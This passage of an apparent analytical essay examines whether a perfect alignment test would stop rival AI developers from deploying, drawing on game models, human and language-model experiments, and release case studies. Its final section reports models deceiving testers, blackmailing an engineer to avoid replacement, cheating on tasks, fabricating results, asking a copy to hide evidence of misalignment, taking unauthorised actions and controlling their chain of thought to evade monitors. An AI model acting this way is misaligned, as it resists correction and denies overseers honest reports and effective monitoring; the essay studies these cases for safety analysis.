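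Tan defends the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. According to Tan, cooperation in that model can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models therefore differ less in how rational rivals respond to danger than in whether it is still possible for nobody to deploy.

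Even in Tan's race, a perfect test could stop deployment, because his threshold depends on the chance that the system is aligned, not on the size of the disaster. If the test proves misalignment, π is 0 and there is no prize. The leader gets −D − I and the follower gets −D, so a rival that deploys first only wastes I. Tan doesn't discuss this case. He predicts that "warning shots", limited disasters that make people expect a larger D, would not stop the race unless they led to new rules. Proof of misalignment could stop it without new rules, because it would remove the reason to win.

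This result depends on the assumption that a misaligned system is worthless to its owner. In the worked example, by contrast, a developer keeps its revenue even if the catastrophe happens. If a model that fails the test can earn money for years before it does serious damage, deploying it is still profitable, and much of the pressure to deploy remains.

Another assumption is about how much a second deployment adds to the risk. Suppose that in the worked example, with L still at 40, each deployment has an independent chance p of causing the catastrophe. At p = 0.5, one deployment gives a 50% risk and two give 75%. A should then hold back even if B deploys, because its payoff would be −26 if it joined in and −22 if it did not. But at p = 1, B's deployment already makes the catastrophe certain. A cannot make matters worse, so it does better to join in and collect the revenue. Proof that deployment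 would cause the catastrophe can therefore make a developer less willing to deploy first but more willing to deploy second. To prevent the catastrophe, the result would have to reach both developers before either had deployed.

Tan also considers rivals who each believe that their own system is safer. This belief gives a developer an extra reason to deploy first, worth D multiplied by the supposed difference in the chance of alignment, so a larger disaster makes the reason stronger. With D at 20, I at 1 and π at 0.5 for its own system, a developer that puts its rival's chance at 0.45 gains 20 × 0.05 = 1 in expected safety by going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer will deploy for any positive prize.

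A perfect test would show whose belief was right. If both systems failed, neither developer could claim that its own was aligned, although each could still argue that its system would do less damage. If only one passed, its developer would have a very strong reason to deploy first. Deploying first would be good for everyone if it kept the failing system off the market, as it does in Tan's model, where the first deployment ends the race. In practice, the rival might deploy its failing system afterwards.

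### Turning shared harm into private harm

A government could use the test to change the payoffs. Tan suggests requiring developers to set aside a large sum before deployment, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. A perfect test would be an ideal basis for that certification. A developer that deployed a failing model would then lose the sum even if no disaster followed, and its rivals would not share the loss.

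Tan calculates that the deposit would have to equal 2D to make a developer as cautious as a planner who counted both rivals' losses. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments, especially of systems that could cause serious but survivable harm.

The penalty can be much smaller if the aim is only to keep models that have failed the test out of use. In the worked example with L at 40, a penalty of slightly more than 6 for deploying a failing model is enough, whether p is 0.2 or 1. A gains 6 by deploying if B deploys, and at most 2 if B holds back, so the penalty makes holding back the better choice in both cases. It has to exceed the private gain from deployment, not the cost of the catastrophe. Tan's figure is larger because he wants developers who don't know whether their systems are aligned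 to weigh the risk as society would. Either penalty would need a government or agreement that could bind both rivals.

Rivals could also agree to share the prize, to make coming second less frightening. In Tan's numerical example with D at 20, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize before the leader became as cautious as the planner. A company would probably find it hard to accept giving up nearly half of what it was competing for.

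### What rivals can see

A firm can more easily trust a rival whose behaviour it can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI and can react to each other. The paper addresses a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 to slow AI progress so that safety research could catch up. In the model, a safety threshold, representing things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed that is slower than the firms' maximum speed of development. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The further above the threshold that firm is, the greater the risk can become.

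Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops some distance above the safety threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high enough.

This seems to contradict Tan's claim that shared danger doesn't slow a race, but waiting has different consequences in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the risk, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival can see the pause and respond. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't reduce the danger at all.

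How risky racing must be before firms would prefer to keep pace with safety depends on how much growth they would give up. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, profits would grow by 5% a year if both firms kept pace with it. Starting from the safety threshold, keeping pace together is worth at least as much to them as racing together only if racing carries a steady risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. In practice, a firm will hold back only if it also cannot gain by secretly pulling ahead.

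Fudenberg and Koh model that problem by assuming that each firm's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. A perfect alignment test would not solve this problem, because a developer could know that both its own model and its rival's had failed without knowing whether the rival was already using its model internally.

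The test could help if developers ran it on each other's models or had a trusted inspector do so. Katzke and Futerman note that countries often reject arms control because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. A test that reported only pass or fail would reveal little about how a model worked. But inspectors would still have to check that the model they tested was the one in use and that the developer had no others.

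Seeing more of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure to race while neither side is close to deployment, since the leader has time to work on safety. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a similar danger in an early model. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The chance that this AI avoids disaster equals the safety level its team chose. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the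 enmity between the teams, so when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

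Information about capability raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or only narrowly ahead, has more reason to cut corners, whereas teams that know nothing about their positions all choose the same moderate level of safety. Less enmity makes every case in the table safer, and at e = 0.5 it is safer for all teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

The information in the model concerns who is ahead, not whether a finished system is safe, so this result does not show that a perfect alignment test is dangerous. Teams choose a chance of disaster in advance and discover the outcome only after the winner has built its AI. A team that learned from a test before deployment that its AI would cause a disaster would gain nothing by deploying it, because disaster is the worst outcome in the model. A team that hated its rival enough to prefer a disaster to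 the rival's success would have a reason to deploy, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out that case. Teams might also take fewer precautions earlier if they expected the test to catch any failure at the end.

Later models add uncertainty and learning to the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh's summary. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race to deploy a risky technology when players can learn more by waiting. In such a race, a perfect test would immediately give developers some of the information they would otherwise have to wait for. A developer whose model passed would have less reason to wait, while one whose model failed would still have to weigh the harm against the advantage of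 going first. The test would not reduce uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, so that reason to underinvest in safety would remain.

### The size of the lead

A developer that is far ahead can hold back and still expect to win, but one that is level with its rival cannot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. Winning safely is worth 1, while catastrophe costs both states C. If the winner takes everything, losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 0.

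Four situations can follow, depending on C and the gap in capability between the states. When the states are equally capable and a small advantage usually decides the race, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. The paper calls this Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does. This is the trust dilemma.
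- If C is above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, a situation called Safe Harmony.

The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. Suppose C is 3 and the leader's advantage is 0.2 on a scale where racing adds 0.15. The leader should pause even if the other state races, because it would probably win anyway and has more to lose from catastrophe. But the other state should race, because if the leader pauses, racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. So a leader's pause can give a weaker rival a reason to race, even at a level of danger where two equal rivals could have agreed to pause.

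The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when extra speed is less likely to decide the race. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C exceeds about 0.8. If the model's measure of technological uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold for a mutual pause is also about 0.8, and above 2.2 each state pauses whatever the other does. Roussel et al. note that Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. also found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier.

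A perfect test could have a very large effect in Roussel's model. If racing were certain to end in catastrophe, instead of having a 15% chance of it, each state should pause whatever the other did, at any positive C. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first and end the race safely, and even a small chance of that would be better than none. In the worked example, by contrast, a developer that holds back can't prevent the catastrophe once its rival deploys.

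Whether a real developer has that option depends on the alignment tax. A developer with a verified-aligned model six weeks from release can shelve the failing one and still hope to compete. If it knows no method that produces a passing model, holding back may mean losing. A failed test also applies only to the model tested, whereas the 15% risk applies to racing as a strategy, so a state whose model failed could continue racing in the hope that its next model would pass.

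The exact thresholds are not reliable forecasts. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% risk figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, each state chooses only once between a complete pause and a race, while real developers can slow down a little, watch their rivals and change their minds. Roussel and colleagues also expect that having more than two players would make a pause less likely, because any single developer could deploy.

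### A race to certain ruin

Katja Grace argued in her 2023 *Time* essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* that a race to certain ruin is not an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the winning country gets something it wants, even if only safety from its rival. If the first AI system to cross some threshold will destroy everyone, including its makers, they gain nothing by building it first. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly writes that the "inevitable winner" of an unchecked race would be AI itself.

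The worked example supports the objection if the catastrophe also wipes out everything that the developers earned before it. Every outcome in which anyone deploys is then worth the same to A, say −40. A should hold back if B does, and gains nothing by deploying if B deploys. Holding back is therefore never the worse choice, and A doesn't have to trust B. The trust dilemma in the original example exists only because a developer facing a loss of 40 still prefers earning 4 beforehand to losing 2.

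One reply to Grace's objection is that real rivals face probable rather than certain ruin. Tan argues that rivals will prefer a slim chance of controlling a powerful system to the certainty that someone else will control it. A state that fears domination as much as extinction could reason this way even at a very high risk. But the argument requires some chance of success. A state that knows its system will destroy it can't deploy that system for protection, so Grace's objection still holds when ruin is certain.

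A failed test would put developers in Grace's situation only if misalignment made ruin certain. If the people deciding whether to deploy thought ruin was not certain, they would still see a possible gain from deploying, and a rival with the same beliefs would give them a reason to hurry.

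## Experiments and exercises that simulate the choice

Game models predict what rational developers would do, and experiments can check whether people behave that way when they have money at stake. In the experiments described here, the experimenters tell players how large a risk is, or how much restraint it takes to avoid a loss, and see whether better knowledge makes them hold back. None of the experiments includes an alignment test. In a two-player race, people took about as many risks when the maximum danger was 90% as when it was 60%. In games about climate change, most groups avoided a shared loss when they knew exactly how much restraint was needed, and almost all failed when they had only a rough idea.

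### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to represent competing companies in a race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

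Choosing Unsafe risked a setback at the end of the race, which wiped out everything the winner had earned but did not affect the loser. A player who chose Unsafe in every round ran the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it in half the rounds ran half that risk. Players knew their group's maximum and could see their rival's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

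The table shows the points a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round of an average race. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

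At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the race is a trust dilemma. Someone choosing between these two strategies at 60% should play Safe only if they are at least 68% confident that the rival will too, but at 90%, being 3% confident is enough. If people reasoned like this, the 90% group should have played Unsafe much less often than the 60% group.

The two groups behaved almost identically. Leaving out the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data. They had expected the higher risk to make people more careful. They had also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to affect how often they played Unsafe, but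 the data did not support that prediction either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the others had played. It chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people did take some notice of the danger. However, this comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the 10% group no longer differed significantly from the others.

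The gradual build-up of risk may explain part of the result. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move adds only 10 percentage points. Against a rival who always plays Safe, that one move wins the race and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. With a maximum risk of 100%, the player would still expect about 98. A developer with a failing model can't take one-ninth of the risk so easily, although it might try something similar by releasing the model to a few customers first.

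The experiment also didn't test the most relevant case, a maximum risk above about 92%. Above that level, always playing Safe would earn more than always playing Unsafe whatever the rival did, so a player choosing between those two strategies wouldn't need to trust the rival. We can't tell from the 90% group whether people would notice this.

### How players responded to their rivals

After the preregistered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, for players who had just played Safe and were roughly level in the race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (the coefficient was 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

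The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again than players who were behind.

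Even the evidence of copying is weaker than a coefficient of 0.607 suggests. Researchers who try several analyses after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance. The preregistered type of analysis accounted for some pairs playing more recklessly than others throughout. In that analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were only about a third higher after a rival's Unsafe move, and the difference just missed statistical significance. The players in a pair also influenced each other from the beginning, so the researchers warn against treating these associations as the effect of a single move.

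If people respond more to rivals than to risk, proof of misalignment might affect a company less than news of a competitor's launch. A board that trusted the test could shelve its failing model and still release it a month later because another company had gone ahead. But the same tendency could also help. Players whose rivals had just played Safe were more likely to play Safe, so a company that visibly held back might make it easier for others to do so.

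### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

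GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model, came closest to people with 54%, but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the most useful information for predicting a person's next move, but it was of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. The models' play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the opening five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races.

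Some models responded to the danger much more than people had. Gemini 3 Flash always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its choices were close to those in a simulation where players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the most, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. In the simulation, Unsafe play fell from 98% of choices when the maximum risk was 60% to about 2% when it was 90%. So caution did earn more when the risk was high enough, but people mostly failed to take advantage of this.

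The models are not reliable stand-ins for executives, because small changes in their instructions had large effects on how they played. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing that description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk in the gambling task was almost unrelated to how they played.

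A model may also give a sensible-looking answer without reasoning correctly about the game. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. In one version of the game, it never played Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about technology, but it played Unsafe in up to about a third of rounds with some other stories that had identical rules. Anyone using such games to predict whether developers would hold back could get almost any answer by changing the model or the prompt.

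The team also tried races with three to five players, which is closer to the real number of leading developers. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

### Avoiding a shared loss

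Experiments on climate change include shared harm, which the race leaves out. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each player received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. The chips represented cuts in emissions, and a player could buy ten at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

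When the threshold was 150 chips, members of a group that split the purchases equally finished with €32.50 each, while members of a group that bought nothing finished with €16 each. Before making their decisions, players could suggest a group target and pledge to buy a certain number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

The experimenters told some groups the exact threshold and others only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

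| What players knew about the threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group out of thirty reduced its risk, by 7%.

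Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden change of this kind. Suppose a group is about to reach the top of the range, and one player is deciding whether to buy the last €1 chip. The player gets 5 cents back, so the chip costs 95 cents on net. If the range is w chips wide, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the player. Buying it is therefore worthwhile only if w is less than about 15.8 (15/0.95), as it is with a range of 10 chips but not with a range of 20. Players face a trust dilemma when the range is narrower than this and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

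By contrast, uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't affect whether groups cooperate, as both theory and the experiment they published in 2012 indicated, according to their 2014 paper. This makes sense if players care about the average loss. A player who expects to lose somewhere between €10 and €20 has about as much reason to prevent it as one who expects to lose exactly €15. But when the threshold is uncertain, each player can hope that their own contribution won't be needed, or fear that it won't be enough.

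### The kind of uncertainty a test would remove

Even a perfect alignment test would leave developers uncertain about how large the loss from deploying a misaligned model would be. The climate experiments suggest that developers could still cooperate despite this uncertainty if they expect a large enough loss on average. This result doesn't help if some developers expect only a minor loss, because they have less reason to cooperate.

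The test comes closer to removing uncertainty about the threshold. If even one failing model in use would cause the catastrophe, developers would know they had to keep every failing model out of use, just as some groups knew they needed 150 chips. But the harm might instead depend on how many failing models are in use, for how long and for what purposes. A perfect test would identify the dangerous models but not how many could be in use before a catastrophe, so each developer could still hope that its own deployment would not cross the threshold.

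Even with full certainty, developers would also face a harder task than the students did. In the version with a threshold of 150, two members of a group could buy nothing and the other eight could still reach the threshold by buying 19 chips each. Developers can't make up for one another like this if deploying a single failing model is enough to cause the harm.

The timing of the information matters too. In real life, developers might have raced for years before a test showed that their models were misaligned. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) examined a similar situation with 240 people in Western Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put participants in groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay enough into a common account to reach a threshold. If it failed, every member lost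 90% of their remaining money.

Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the latter unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The more precise warning increased cooperation and made a catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. The less precise warning did not have this effect.

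Late information may arrive after people have stopped cooperating or when too little time remains to act. In this game, a group could contribute at most $120 during the last five rounds, so after the more precise warning it could be certain of safety only if it had already contributed at least $12. Similarly, a developer that learns its model is misaligned before launch has an advantage over one that learns it after customers depend on the model.

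### Why the race and climate results differ

The results of the two kinds of experiment seem to conflict on whether better knowledge makes people hold back, but the experiments changed different things. The racers always knew the exact risk, and the experimenters varied its size. Barrett and Dannenberg's games kept the average threshold at 150 and varied how precisely players knew it. Raising a known danger from 60% to 90% differs from telling a group exactly what it must do to be safe. A failed test could do some of both, since it would raise developers' estimates of the danger and show which models they had to hold back.

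The rewards for going ahead also differed. A racer who played Unsafe could win a prize worth far more than everything else in the game, whereas a student who bought no chips saved a few euros but did not overtake anyone. Private harm should make restraint easier, as in the example of the aircraft maker, but the race shows how a large prize can weaken that effect. A setback was hardly worse than losing, because a winner who suffered one finished with nothing and a careful player who lost to a reckless rival could expect to finish with only about 5 points. Similarly, a start-up that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second may see a scandal that would bankrupt it as hardly worse than losing the race.

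In the race, each Unsafe move made a setback somewhat more likely, so a player could always justify one more. In the climate game, the harm came all at once. A group that knew its threshold was 150 chips and bought 149 suffered the entire loss, so it was obvious why each member's share mattered.

Finally, the students could make proposals and promises, while the racers could communicate only through their moves, which probably made a considerable difference. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups with rich and poor members were much more likely to avoid a catastrophe when they could exchange non-binding pledges. The rich players used the pledges to signal that they would make up for having given less at the start. AI developers can talk to each other and make public promises, so they are more like the students in this respect.

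AI developers are more like the racers in other respects. A developer that deploys first may win customers permanently, and the harm may fall on everyone. None of these experiments combines a large prize for the winner with a loss that careful players share. None starts players off unsure about their own product and then tells them it has failed. An experiment that did both would be a much better guide to the effect of a perfect test.

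### Small stakes and lay players

Participants in the race received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the gambling task. Higher stakes could make players either more or less cautious. People who are happy to gamble with a few pounds might be much more careful with a company, a career or their own lives, but people who wouldn't take many risks for £2 might take them for a chance to lead an industry worth hundreds of billions.

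An Unsafe choice in the race also harmed nobody outside the game. The rival might lose the prize, but the player didn't risk a regulator's investigation or an employee's resignation. Shame, legal liability or concern for strangers might stop an executive from deploying a model that had failed a perfect test, but this experiment was unlikely to detect such an effect. The climate games come closer because a selfish choice could cost nine other people €15 each, but the players remained anonymous.

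The participants were mostly students and people who do online studies for money. Executives know more about their business and have longer to think, but they also have investors to satisfy and years of work in a product. Several people usually take part in a company's decision, and an engineer or lawyer may raise an objection that a lone player would never hear. We therefore can't infer from the 56% of Unsafe choices that about half of developers would deploy a failing model. It is more reasonable to check whether the explanations for the players' choices, such as copying a rival or hoping that someone else will do the work, also fit what companies have done.

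Tabletop exercises address some of these weaknesses by having people act out a longer and more detailed scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), analyse Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible futures for AI. Its organisers ran about half of the games without payment and others for paying clients, and the charity that now manages it also aims to raise awareness of AI risks. People who sign up probably expect to hear about those risks, which may make them more cautious than they would be at work. They may also race out of curiosity, because nothing terrible happens if they lose. Exercises like this help researchers discover moves that a simple game doesn't allow, such as a government stepping in or a company leaving an agreement, but they are a poor way to estimate how often a real company would shelve a model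 that failed the test.

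## Models released although faults were known

Real companies have faced milder versions of the choice people make in these exercises. Several developers have released a model after they or outside testers found that it deceived people, cheated or made things up. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some early users. Microsoft kept it online but limited the length of conversations. More recent cases have better records of what the developer knew, how sure it was, what it would have lost by waiting and what happened afterwards.

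These developers had warnings about mild or partial faults, not proof of dangerous goals. Outsiders know only about the faults that a developer or tester disclosed. Companies that publish bad results may handle them better than companies that don't, so the public record may make the industry look more careful than it is.

### Repairs before release

The strongest warning came in 2025, when Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4 before its release. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and the model sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo didn't think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it, even inside the company.

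Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. The company thought the early version deceived people mainly because it was too willing to obey harmful instructions. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset relevant to this problem. It restored the data and made several other changes before release. Anthropic already knew about the problem, so it might have made these changes without Apollo's advice.

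Anthropic was less certain about the final version, because it had no results from Apollo's tests of that version. It inferred from its own similar scenarios that the repaired model behaved roughly like models already in use. Some faults remained. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when its replacement would share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement, and it did not think the model tended to behave this way in ordinary use. It concluded that the faults were not a "major new risk", but conceded that a more capable model might be somewhat more dangerous.

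Anthropic might not have lost much by holding Opus 4 back. Its other new model, Claude Sonnet 4, seemed much better aligned, although Anthropic ran fewer tests on it. Fortune (2025) reported that both models beat OpenAI's latest models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a software engineering benchmark. Anthropic could have released only Sonnet 4 and still led on that benchmark, but customers who wanted its most capable model would have had to wait.

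Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and advised customers to be careful with instructions that encourage Opus 4 to act boldly on its own. If the repaired Opus 4 had failed a perfect test, Anthropic could not have argued that the repair was probably good enough.

### Faults that OpenAI judged tolerable

OpenAI had a much vaguer warning before it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. Some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But it did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company weighed the testers' impressions against the good test and trial results and decided to launch.

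OpenAI's updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI would have lost very little by waiting, because customers already had the previous version. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the rollout started, and restored the earlier version in about a day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI would have lost very little by waiting, so the launch is stronger evidence that it gave little weight to its testers' impressions than that it was under commercial pressure. At the time, the company used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, not to block launches. A perfect alignment test might have changed nothing if OpenAI had used it the same way. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to consider such faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers'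 impressions and users liked the model.

OpenAI had more precise evidence about o3, a reasoning model that it had released earlier the same month. On a test of questions about people, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 33%, against 16% for an earlier model, o1. o3 made more claims overall, so it also answered more questions correctly (59% against 47%). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, detected o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. Apollo found that o3 sometimes broke a rule and then lied about it, although it scored lower than o1 on tests of scheming. Neither group thought that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe.

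If OpenAI had held o3 back, its customers would have gone without a model that METR found more capable than any other public one. They would have kept using o1, which was more accurate than o3 in one respect but did worse on Apollo's tests. Users soon complained that o3 made things up. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, but it did not withdraw o3, which it has since retired.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, there was little doubt that the model misbehaved. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating was so common that METR could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. According to R&D World,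 OpenAI acknowledged instances of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because it might have learned to hide them.

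OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report, and the company could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July (Enterprise DNA, *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*), 13 days after METR's report. How much OpenAI would have lost by waiting depends on the measure. On a benchmark that R&D World cites, Sol scored 88.8, barely ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.0, but a mode that divides the work among several agents raised the score to 91.9. If cheating counts as failure, Sol's time horizon was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than that of Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. So Sol was a strong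 product, but it did not put OpenAI far ahead.

Sol also misbehaved in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI found that agents in one of its security exercises had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Sol took two of them, with its safeguards against misuse turned off, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. OpenAI nevertheless continued to use Sol in its own work, including to monitor the next model's reasoning in tests.

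### Restrictions on a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released that next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Its chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour, and it has more control over what it writes there. The table compares the two models. Most of these tests were deliberately difficult, and the testers often turned safeguards off, so the rates are much higher than in normal use.

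| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved seriously in simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Tried to get around a barrier after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unauthorised attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
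| Followed instructions to alter its chain of thought, at similar lengths | 16.1% | 60.9% |

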